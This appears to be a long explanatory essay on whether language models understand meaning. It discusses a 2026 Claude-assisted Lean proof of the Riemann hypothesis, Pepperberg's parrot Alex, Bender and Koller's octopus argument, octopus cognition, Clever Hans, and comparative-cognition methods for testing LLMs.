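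Specialists have worked through one of the October proofs, that of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs, equals zero only where the input's real part is exactly ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4 and so on. The weaker form, called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, says that the real part of a zero never exceeds some fixed number below 1. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof needed no new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

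This is a different kind of recombination from the one Bender and colleagues described. To join two theorems, a mathematician has to make the conclusion of one satisfy the conditions of the other, and the papers containing them may share almost no phrases. People make many of their discoveries this way too. Terence Tao had said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

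### How far people have checked the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis, which he found with Claude, is too long for anyone to read. A day after he released it, the communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked four things:

- Mathlib already contained a correct statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined.
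- Alpöge's code compiled without errors on dozens of people's computers.
- The theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two separate tools.
- Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The third check matters because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Andrew Sutherland's records at MIT also show that the five main theorems rely on no unproved assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof covers one family of generalisations, for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader versions. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

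Lean's checker provides an independent check on Claude's work because it applies fixed rules of logic, whereas Claude's output depends on learned probabilities, and a bug in one checker is unlikely to recur in others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. The proof is about as secure as a proof can be before anyone has understood it. The Clay Mathematics Institute applies a different standard to its prize, requiring publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that the institute was still undecided.

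Claude is unlikely to have copied the proof. No complete proof had been published, and the only known rival is an unfinished 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who worked on it without AI for almost 12 years. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, said the two approaches are completely different, according to the New York Times report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

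### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge says he chose the starting point, Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Claude suggested the square root of a quantity X in the argument, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). The work took about six weeks, and Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

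Alpöge's guidance may have mattered a great deal. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Anthropic reported that, earlier in the year, Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis and had instead produced a smaller result about the function's zeros. The November proof came from an internal version of Claude working with an expert, so it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from Alpöge.

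The evidence for this division of labour is much weaker than the evidence for the proof, because Lean can certify a proof but can't establish who had the ideas. Nearly all of it comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. He admits that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, citing The Washington Post, adds that it wasn't clear how much computing power the work had used.

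### The critics' reply

Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, whose techniques were also used in the October proof, objected that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the November proof "doesn't answer it at all". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects his and other reactions. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called what Alpöge had released "garbled". These are fair complaints about a proof that no person yet fully understands, but they concern what mathematicians can learn from it. An unreadable proof can still contain original ideas. The October proof also looked strange until specialists had worked through it.

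Another possible reply is that Lean deserves much of the credit. A single bad line can ruin a proof, and if a model got 99.99 per cent of its lines right, a 17-million-line proof would still contain about 1,700 bad ones. Claude almost certainly needed Lean's error messages to find and repair its mistakes. But Lean only rejects bad steps, and Claude still had to propose good ones. There are far too many possible proofs to find this one by guessing at random, so Claude's guesses must have been very good.

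None of this refutes the claim about meaning. Lean accepts a proof if its symbols follow the rules, whatever they stand for. Skill with form alone should therefore take a system further in mathematics than in any other subject, and even a flawless proof about prime numbers can't show that its author knows what a number is. Understanding AI adds that this ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

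### Alex

In 1977 Irene Pepperberg bought a grey parrot, about a year old, from a pet shop in Chicago. She named him Alex and worked with him until he died in 2007. By then he could use about 100 English labels for objects, colours, shapes, materials and numbers.

Pepperberg taught Alex mainly by the model/rival method, which she adapted from the ethologist Dietmar Todt. Two people sat in front of him with something he wanted, such as a cork. One asked the other, "What's this?" If the second person said "cork", she got the cork to play with. If she answered wrongly, the first person scolded her and took the cork away. She was both a model for Alex to copy and a rival for the cork. The two then swapped roles so that Alex could see that either person might ask or answer. He could join in at any time, and when he said "cork", he got the cork.

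Alex's reward was the thing he had named, whereas many animal trainers give the same food for every correct response. Social interaction also mattered. Pepperberg later trained two younger parrots, Alo and Kyaaro, with live models for some labels and with audio or video recordings for others. They learned to use the labels from the live sessions but not those from the recordings.

Pepperberg tested whether Alex could do more than name things. The table lists four of her tests. It gives scores for his first answer to each question if she reported those scores separately.

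| Ability | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same and different (1987) | Looking at two objects, say whether colour, shape or material is the same, or is different | 69 of 99 with familiar objects, 79 of 96 with new ones |
| Absence (1988) | Say "none" if nothing is the same or nothing is different | About four in five |
| Counting in a mixture (1994) | "How many blue key?", with red and blue keys and trucks on the tray | 45 of 54 |
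| Understanding number words (2005) | "What colour four?", with groups of two, four and six blocks | 58 of 66 |

Alex would have got about one in three correct on the first and last of these by guessing. On the same-and-different test, he did better with new objects than with familiar ones, the opposite of what would happen if he had memorised the answers. Pepperberg thought he might have tried harder with the new objects because he got to keep them for a while. Alex also had to take account of the question, because the same pair of objects could require two different answers. For a red wooden square and a red wooden triangle, "shape" is the correct answer to "What's different?" but the wrong answer to "What's same?"

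During the number tests, Alex used the word "none" in a way nobody had trained him to. Asked "What colour three?", he kept answering "five", although the tray held no group of five. The experimenter eventually asked, "What colour five?", and Alex said "none". He had learned to say it when nothing about a pair of objects was the same or nothing was different, and had apparently extended it to a missing quantity. Pepperberg then included six more questions about missing quantities, and he got five right.

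### Doubts about Alex

Pepperberg took precautions against accidentally helping Alex. She mixed questions on different topics so that he couldn't guess the kind of answer from the previous question. In many tests, one person showed him the objects while the main trainer sat with her back turned and repeated what she heard. This also reduced the risk that someone who knew the correct answer would hear it in an unclear squawk.

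The parrot answered 58 of 66 questions correctly, which is unlikely to be luck. His true success rate was probably between 78 and 94 per cent. A better reason for doubt is that nearly all of these results come from one parrot with decades of daily training, so they show what a grey parrot can learn, not what most of them do. Some published percentages also include repeated attempts after a mistake, so the figures for first answers are safer to use.

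The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had earlier tried to teach a chimpanzee sign language, thought that Alex had learned rote responses to whatever was in front of him. The test with two questions about one pair rules out rote responses in the sense of a fixed answer to a fixed object. But Terrace was probably right if "rote" means that Alex answered questions without having a language. Alex had little grammar and told no stories, and Pepperberg was careful to call what he learned labels and a communication code.

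### What the comparison gets right and wrong

Alex and an LLM learned words in almost opposite ways. Alex learned each label over many sessions with the object in view, usually because he wanted the object. Alo and Kyaaro learned nothing useful from recorded words alone. An LLM starts with only recorded words, more than any animal could hear in a lifetime, and from them it can learn to write software and help prove theorems, a far wider range of abilities than Alex had.

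Alex, a grey parrot, had a purpose in speaking, which Bender and colleagues say language models lack. When he asked for a banana and got a nut, he often refused the nut and asked again. A model can write a convincing request for a banana, but it has no use for one. An AI agent that asks for a file and rejects the wrong one comes closer to having a purpose, though it needs the file for a task that a user gave it.

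"Parrot" is a fair description of LLMs when they reproduce memorised novels or give the borrowed account of carrying the one. It is also a useful warning that fluent text need not come from anyone who means it. The word is wrong if it implies that models only copy, or that they never represent what their words describe. The new proofs count against the first idea, and the Othello network and the Dallas experiment count against the second.

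This description of parrots fits a pet that says "hello" to an empty room, but not Pepperberg's parrot Alex. When Alex asked for a cork, Pepperberg could check whether he wanted one by giving him something else and watching what he did. Nobody has an equally simple test of whether a language model means what it writes.

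## Octopuses: meaning without experience, and intelligence of another kind

Perhaps the best-known argument that language models don't understand what they write is a story about an octopus that learns to imitate English messages without ever seeing what they describe. Bender and Koller (2020) tell the story in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) to support their claim that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". By "a priori" they mean that reasoning can show this without an experiment.

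### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. Earlier visitors left telegraphs joined by an underwater cable, and A and B use them to exchange messages. O, a hyper-intelligent deep-sea octopus, taps the cable. He can't visit or see the islands, and at first he knows no English, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time he learns to predict B's replies accurately. He also notices that some words occur in similar contexts, so that one can often replace another.

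Eventually O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A, pretending to be B. He may well fool A while they exchange small talk, because those messages mainly serve a social purpose and only need to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks for B's suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he can't try out the instructions. But B often answered similar messages about mangoes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she assumes the sender understood her.

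Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she means and can't help. If A survived, she would realise that she wasn't talking to B.

### Form, intent and conventional meaning

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what someone wants to achieve with the words, and it concerns something outside language. Meaning is then a relation between the two:

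M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains every pair (e, i) where people can use expression e to evoke intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

Expressions also have a conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever people use them. Each language supplies its own relation:

C ⊆ E × S

C contains pairs (e, s) of expressions and their conventional meanings. Suppose a guest says "It's cold in here." The conventional meaning s is that the room's temperature is low, which the host could check with a thermometer. The guest's intent i may be to get the host to shut the window. The host infers s from her knowledge of English, then infers i from s, the open window and what she knows about the guest.

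With these definitions, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning connects expressions to something outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict text receives the expressions without the things they are connected to.
3. Expressions alone don't contain enough information to work out those connections.
4. Therefore, a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning.

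Bender and Koller also predict that a system that has learned only from form will eventually fail a sufficiently sensitive test, as O does with the bear, because people constantly form new intents.

### Meaning as a network of concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) question whether meaning depends heavily on things outside language. People understand "justice" although there is no object to point to, and "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and people would still recognise it as a stamp if they paid for it and it got a letter delivered.

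On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, such as payment, letters and delivery. A model can learn many of these relations from text. So O would know a good deal about what "coconut" means, but not what one looks like.

These examples refute the theory that a word's meaning is the object it refers to, but Bender and Koller don't hold that theory. They accept that communicative intents can be about bank accounts or purely hypothetical worlds, so "justice" isn't a problem for them. They object that relations between expressions leave out what people use language to do. Piantadosi and Hill reply that models' words come from structured internal states, and that models probably do some implicit planning. Anthropic's Dallas experiment later gave this reply some support, because changing the model's internal representation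 of Texas changed its answer.

But relations between concepts can't supply all of meaning. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before the discovery of chemistry, people on both planets would associate "water" with rain, thirst and washing in the same way, but they would be talking about different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference is part of the meaning of some words. They argue that O has part of the meaning of "coconut", which is much easier to defend than the claim that he has all of it.

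### Borrowed reference

Twin Earth suggests that a word's reference depends partly on its history. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use this idea to argue against the premise that a model receives only form. They imagine ants at a picnic whose trail happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student called Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and it is the only thing Luke has ever read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano.

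Unlike the ants, Luke has still made a claim about Peano, though a false one. His word refers to Peano because he learned it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. A model's training text comes from the same community, so the model's words might refer in the same way, even if it has no more information about Peano than Luke does.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. They leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, and whether it can intend, even implicitly, to use words as that community does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model can't have this intention. To borrow a word's reference, a speaker has to intend to use it as others do. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke's point that someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" is no longer referring to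 the emperor.

A speaker's intentions also determine which meaning an ambiguous word has. In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It turns out to be a baseball bat. Most people would judge her statement false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in an LLM could determine which meaning "bat" has, since the LLM encodes the word as the same list of numbers in either case.

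This is true only at the first step of the computation. As the numbers pass through the network, each layer adds information from the surrounding words, so the model represents "bat" differently after "cave" than after "baseball". Hattiangadi and Schoubye also count an internal state as an implicit intention if it represents what the speaker wants to communicate and explains her words. The Dallas experiment found a similar internal state, although Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that it represented only the word "Texas" and neighbouring words, not the US state.

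Their objection is stronger for words that depend on context. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. The history of English can't settle who "she" is. Borrowed reference works best for names, and *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) notes that a related theory by the philosopher Koch covers only names and certain basic terms. The paper adds that such theories don't explain how borrowed reference could guide what a model does.

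O's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even if he couldn't pick one out of a pile, just as Luke couldn't recognise Peano in a photograph. Borrowed reference could make a model's words about something without giving the model any knowledge of it. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that whether a model's words refer is a different question from whether the model can learn meaning from form.

### How much of the world text contains

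The premise that expressions don't contain enough information is the most doubtful of the three. A common objection is that the internet contains far more text than two islanders could write. Bender and Koller reply that the amount doesn't matter, because O can listen for as long as he likes. To keep giving sensible replies without learning meaning, he would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

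But O could look for a theory that explains the messages. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares O to early astronomers, who couldn't touch the planets but worked out how they move. Many theories can fit the same observations, and a preference for simple ones helps a learner choose among them. On this view, the kind of theories a learner prefers matters, as well as how much text it sees. Astronomers had some advantages over O, though, since they could choose where to look and knew what a moving object was.

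In his 2020 essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, the language researcher Julian Michael asks how much help O would need from outside the text. Suppose O has learned from the messages where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and vivid to washed out, but doesn't know what any of these words refer to. He then swims ashore, and A shows him examples of light, dark, warm and so on. He can now pick out lavender, although nobody has shown it to him. Michael concludes that O learned the meaning of "lavender" partly from the messages and partly from A's examples.

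O might still need that visit to learn what "left" and "right" mean. In a mirror-image copy of the world, people's hearts would be on the other side, but if people there also swapped the words "left" and "right", they would still write that the heart is on the left, and their books would be nearly the same as ours. However much ordinary text O read, he couldn't tell which of the two worlds it came from. A single gesture by A would settle this, along with the meaning of "clockwise" and many other words.

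Michael quotes Bender's comment in a conference chat that a learner with a "toe hold" in the world could combine it with the structure of language "to get a long ways". She didn't necessarily accept his conclusion. But if a small toehold is enough, form could still teach most of meaning, which makes the claim that form alone can't teach meaning much weaker.

Programming languages make the same problem easier to see. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program run. They think it is absurd to expect such a model to work out what a program would do. However, the code includes tests written by programmers, such as a check that a function returns 16 when given 4. Bender and Koller concede that these tests provide partial grounding, but only if the developer has equipped the model to recognise them.

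Michael answers that the learner may hardly need special equipment. When a model has to predict the number at the end of that line, the most reliable way to get it right is, in effect, to run the function. Training therefore rewards the model for working out what code does, even though it sees only text. Programmers may choose unusually simple cases for their tests, though, and this could still mislead the model.

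### From GPT-2 to current models

Bender and Koller also tried their examples on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They gave it the beginning of a story in which Robinson, chased by a bear, asks a survivalist what to do with some sticks, and recorded the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist told Robinson to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, he told Robinson to hold the sticks over his head until his heart stopped. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", and it gave seven, six, ten, five and, once, no answer. They wrote that such sums were beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

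The prediction about arithmetic failed almost at once. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen ran some of the same prompts on GPT-3 in 2020. The model got the arithmetic questions right and, after some work on the prompt, produced reasonable advice about the bear. Guerzhoy writes that researchers have since taught small networks to add whole numbers. Today's models do far harder mathematics, as the proofs of 2026 show.

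GPT-2's failures were weak evidence that it lacked understanding. O trained on B's replies and then had to imitate B, so his test matched his training. But GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages, and a story in which a survivalist gives absurd advice is a good continuation. A model that can add three and five correctly could still write a character who gets the sum wrong. GPT-3's success with the bear was also weak evidence of understanding, since its training data probably included official advice about bears.

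The successes don't refute the whole argument. Bender and Koller claimed only that a model trained on form would fail at least one sufficiently sensitive test. Their claim is hard to disprove because a model that passes one test could still fail another. They discuss, for example, systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without seeing any translations. They say that if such a system matched ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding.

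More plausibly, the new results weaken the premise about information. In 2020 it seemed reasonable to think that a text predictor couldn't work out the rules of arithmetic or keep track of a situation that nobody had shown it. Networks trained on Othello moves have since learned to track the board, which nobody had shown them. Bender told TIME that expecting a system to learn what isn't in its training data is expecting "magic", but these networks could infer the board from its effects on the moves. In a later public debate, described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, Bender again argued that LLMs don't really understand.

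Experts were divided even before most of these results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also reports computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that researchers should settle the question by studying what models represent.

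### Images, tools and feedback

Current models aren't purely language models. Bender and Koller accept that a system can learn meaning to the extent that its training data includes something besides form. Many models now train on captioned images, agents run programs and receive the results, and people rate models' answers. These connect words to images, program behavior and human judgments, respectively.

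| Addition to text | What it connects words to | What remains missing |
|---|---|---|
| Images with captions | How things look | Weight, taste, what happens when someone pushes them |
| Running programs | What code does | Most things outside a computer |
| People's ratings of answers | Whether a reply suited the reader | Why it did or didn't |
| Cameras and motors on a robot | What follows from an action | The needs and feelings behind many human intents |

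Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on English text and on a separate set of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which picture. If someone asks it how many dogs in a photograph are jumping, the model has no way to connect the word "dog" to the dogs in the picture. Training on captioned images supplies that connection. As early as 2022, Piantadosi and Hill cited evidence that models trained on both images and text matched human judgements better than models trained on text alone.

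For code, running programs may remove the objection altogether. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function that takes its inputs to its outputs. An agent that can run a program on any input can observe as much of that function as it needs. Their definition in this example does not include what the programmer wanted the program for.

Human intent is harder to observe. Bender and Koller point out that children learn words largely by attending to the same thing as another person. In one study, toddlers learned a new word from someone who was looking at an object with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Pepperberg's younger parrots also learned labels from people but not from recordings. These findings are about children and parrots, and models learn language differently, from internet text. Still, the findings suggest that a user who says "No, I meant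 the other file" gives a model a kind of information that ordinary text rarely provides.

The octopus test therefore doesn't show that current models lack meaning, because they no longer learn in the way it describes. It does identify what to test for, which is whether a model's advice works when someone follows it. For example, an assistant that has never touched a rope might still give advice that produces a working catapult.

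### The animal itself

Bender and Koller could have used any clever animal that never visits land. Real octopuses are almost the opposite of O, because they have no language but constantly handle, taste and take apart the things around them.

The last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small, worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. By comparison, the last common ancestor of people and parrots lived about 320 million years ago. Octopuses and vertebrates therefore evolved large brains separately, so studying octopuses can help us find out which features of intelligence depend on a particular kind of brain.

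A common octopus has around 500 million neurons, about two-thirds of them in its arms. In 2001 German Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an arm and the brain and stimulated the arm's nerves. The arm reached out in almost the same way as in a living octopus, so the details of that movement must come from the arm itself.

The brain can still direct an arm. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues built a transparent maze in which an octopus had to push one arm through a tube and into one of three compartments. The arm had to leave the water to get there, so it couldn't follow the taste of the food. Most of the octopuses learned to guide the arm to the visually marked compartment. Popular accounts therefore exaggerate when they say, as they sometimes do, that an octopus has nine separate minds.

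Octopuses are also good at some practical problems. In *Pull or Push? Octopuses Solve a Puzzle Problem* (2016), Jonas Richter, Binyamin Hochner and Michael Kuba trained seven octopuses to get food from an L-shaped container. They then put the container behind a partition with a tight hole, so an octopus had to turn the container and combine pulling with pushing or letting go. In later stages, they changed the container's starting position or made the partition opaque. The octopuses slowed down at each change but soon adapted, and all seven completed every stage. This is good evidence of flexible learning, though it doesn't show whether the octopuses pictured a solution before trying it.

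Unlike O, some wild octopuses have direct experience of coconuts. In 2009 Julian Finn and colleagues described veined octopuses in Indonesia that dug up discarded coconut shells, carried them across the sea floor and later used them as shelters. Carrying a shell slows the animal down and gives it little protection on the way, so the benefit comes only later. Many biologists count this as tool use, but it needn't involve a plan, and it may be an inherited habit that octopuses once practised with large seashells.

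### Whether octopuses learn by watching

The most disputed result comes from *Observational Learning in Octopus vulgaris*, which Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto published in 1992. They trained some octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one, with food as a reward and a mild electric shock as punishment. Other octopuses watched four trials from a neighbouring tank. When alone with both balls, the observers mostly attacked the one they had seen the trained octopus attack. They learned this faster than the trained octopuses had, although nobody had rewarded them for it. Octopuses are probably colour-blind, so they would have told the balls apart by brightness.

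Watching another octopus grab a ball may simply have drawn the observers' attention to it, so that they attacked it without learning that choosing it brought a reward. Independent replications are also scarce, which is a serious weakness in a surprising result.

Some critics doubt the result because octopuses mostly live alone. Their mothers die around the time the eggs hatch, and common octopuses live only a year or two, so they have few chances to learn from each other. But an animal might learn from watching others through the same general ability it uses to learn from anything else it sees. Red-footed tortoises also live mostly alone, and in a 2010 experiment they learned to walk round a fence after watching another tortoise do it. The octopus result could therefore be right, but one experiment with a choice between two balls isn't enough to establish it.

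### What eight arms prove

According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues mention the octopus's arms to show that general intelligence can't require every ability. People can't control eight arms separately, but nobody thinks this means they lack general intelligence. So a model's failure at one kind of task doesn't by itself show that the model lacks general intelligence.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands that a model do everything, but it doesn't show which abilities a general intelligence can do without. The comment's own definition covers only cognitive tasks that people can do, so being unable to control eight arms doesn't count against people or models. Remembering yesterday's conversation is such a task, so a model that can't do it falls short of the definition.

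Octopus arms are also an awkward example for Chen and colleagues to choose, because they used Stephen Hawking to argue that motor abilities aren't necessary for intelligence. The arms even control much of their own movement. Clark's nutcracker would be a better example. This bird hides tens of thousands of seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later. Memory for places is clearly a cognitive ability, and few people could match the nutcracker's.

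An octopus would score close to zero on most AGI tests that compare machines with people, because nearly all of those tests use language. The score would be poor evidence of how well the octopus solves problems with its arms and senses.

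## How researchers of animal minds rule out false positives and false negatives

A language test would give a false negative for an octopus, because it would not detect abilities the animal has. In a false positive, a subject appears to have an ability it lacks. The best-known case among animals is a horse called Clever Hans. In the early 1900s his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, showed him to crowds in Germany. Von Osten spoke or wrote out a sum, and Hans tapped the answer with his hoof. Hans also seemed to understand fractions, tell the time and spell out words.

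Fraud seemed unlikely, since Hans often answered strangers correctly when von Osten was away. A group of experts examined Hans in 1904 and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, for example by holding up a number card without looking at it. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer, and right less than one time in ten when the questioner didn't. He also failed when blinkers stopped him from seeing the questioner.

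Pfungst found the cue by watching the questioners as well as the horse. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof. When the taps reached the right number, they relaxed, and their heads rose a little. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second, and von Osten did not know that he was giving these signals. Pfungst could make Hans start and stop by moving the same way on purpose, whatever the question was.

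Researchers can make the same mistake with language models. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, developers train models to please people, and models are good at detecting what a user wants. Someone who asks "What is wrong with this argument?" has already told the model that something is wrong. The remedy, much like Pfungst's, is to ask the same neutral question about good and bad arguments, and to have it written by someone who doesn't know which arguments are good.

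### Reading too much or too little into behaviour

Anthropomorphism means explaining an animal's behaviour in terms of human thoughts and feelings without good evidence. For example, in 1882 Darwin's friend George Romanes wrote about scorpions that attempted suicide and foxes that sought revenge after a failed hunt.

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that an action should not be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. Morgan had watched his terrier learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog put its head through the wrong gaps in the railings for weeks, lifted the latch by accident, and slowly became quicker at it. A visitor who had not seen the dog learn might have thought that it understood latches.

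Caution can go too far. Under the influence of behaviourism, many psychologists in the early and middle 20th century refused to discuss animals' mental states. Scientists also thought that only humans used tools, so Jane Goodall met scepticism when she reported in 1960 that chimpanzees fished for termites with sticks.

The primatologist Frans de Waal called this opposite error "anthropodenial", refusing in advance to credit animals with humanlike abilities. The philosopher Cameron Buckner described another error, "anthropofabulation", which is measuring animals against an idealised human. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, connects both to debates about AI. He observes that people rely heavily on rules of thumb and familiar patterns, so it is unfair to dismiss a model for doing the same.

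Gilestro, who studies insects, cites a 2017 bumblebee experiment as an example of evidence that should change minds. Bees watched another bee move a distant ball to a target for sugar water. When alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead, so they weren't just copying what they had seen. A sceptic can still say that the bees learned something simpler than it looks, but has to say what.

These labels describe bad reasons for a conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. For example, someone who refuses to test a model may be right that it lacks an ability.

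### Competence and performance

False positives and false negatives both come from confusing competence, which is what a subject can do, with performance, which is what it does in a particular test. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz illustrate false negatives with one example from dogs and one from language models.

In one test of dogs, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container out of sight, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the treat, and researchers concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container distracted the dogs, so they followed it instead of the treat. Other kinds of tests now suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

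Language models used to do badly at adding large numbers, partly because of how software splits digits into tokens. If it groups digits in threes from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 999999 becomes 999 and 999. The final tokens, 7 and 999, cover different columns, so the model can't simply add them and carry. Grouping from the right turns 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567, and its last token then lines up with the last 999. Models did much better with numbers split this way, so they had some ability to add that the usual format was hiding.

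A test of whether a model can add should remove obstacles that have nothing to do with adding. Failures caused by those obstacles can still matter, because a firm that wants its invoices added up needs a system that can handle their usual format.

### Five principles

In *Position*, a 2025 paper for a machine-learning conference, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues drew five principles from research on animals and applied them to language models.

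Researchers of animal minds start by designing controls as an opponent of their hypothesis would. In the 1960s, chimpanzees learned to look at a sample picture and choose the matching one, and were right more than 90 per cent of the time. Further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose in which situation, rather than the general idea of matching. Researchers testing an LLM can take the same approach by listing the ways it could get a high score without the ability in question and, for each one, adding a test condition in which it would fail.

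Researchers should also vary the materials. When Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace tested whether macaques could judge the number of shapes on a screen, the monkeys might have judged the total coloured area instead. Keeping the area constant created another clue, because the shapes then got smaller as their number rose. Brannon and Terrace used seven sets of images to rule out such clues. The number of examples can matter too. Pigeons trained on a matching task with 24 pictures memorised the answers, whereas pigeons trained with up to 768 learned the general rule. Researchers testing a model can change the names, symbols and wording while keeping the problem the same.

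The third principle is to study failures, because two subjects with the same score can fail in different ways. The dogs who went to the container revealed what they were tracking. Similarly, a model that goes wrong only when a conclusion contradicts common knowledge may be answering from what it already knows.

A fourth recommendation is to distinguish behaviour from the mechanism behind it. Adult meerkats bring their pups injured prey, and less of it as the pups get older. This helps the pups learn to hunt, but nobody knows whether the adults have any idea what the pups know. Biologists therefore call it "functional" teaching. Rane and colleagues suggest a similar label for models that pass tests about other people's beliefs, until there is evidence of how they do it.

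The last principle is to design tests that suit the subject, so that it doesn't fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Gibbons once seemed unable to use tools, but the tools were lying on the ground, and gibbons' hands are built for swinging through trees. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. Asterisk compares this to adding "Let's think step by step" to a question, which helped GPT-3 with word problems by letting it write out its reasoning.

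An allowance like this is fair only if the test still measures the claimed ability. Hanging up the tools is fine in a test of tool use, but it would spoil a test of whether an animal can pick things up. Rane and colleagues recommend accounting for models' lack of physical experience, which makes sense in a study of abstract reasoning. Someone who claims that a model has the full range of human abilities can't ask for the same allowance.

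### Testing GPT-4o like a pigeon

Rane and colleagues tried out their principles on transitive inference, which means working out from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" that A is bigger than C. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now several generations old. Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically* reports that most of the primates, birds and insects that researchers have tested can pass such tasks.

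They began with simple questions about three or four items. Then they gave the model six comparisons between neighbours in an order of seven items, and asked about every possible pair. They wrote the comparisons with the word "bigger" or the sign ">", and used three kinds of item:

- animal names in their true order of size;
- animal names in reverse order, so that the prompt contradicted the facts;
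- random strings of eight characters.

The last test copied one that psychologists use with animals. It used seven unrelated words, which we can call A to G. In each practice trial, the model saw two neighbouring words, picked one and learned whether it was correct. A was always correct against B, B against C, and so on down to F against G. An introductory prompt explained the procedure, but nothing in the trials indicated that one word was "bigger" than another. After 60 practice trials, ten for each pair, Rane and colleagues tested the model on pairs of words that had never appeared together, such as B and F. They left out A and G because A had always been right and G always wrong. They ran the whole procedure ten times with new pairings.

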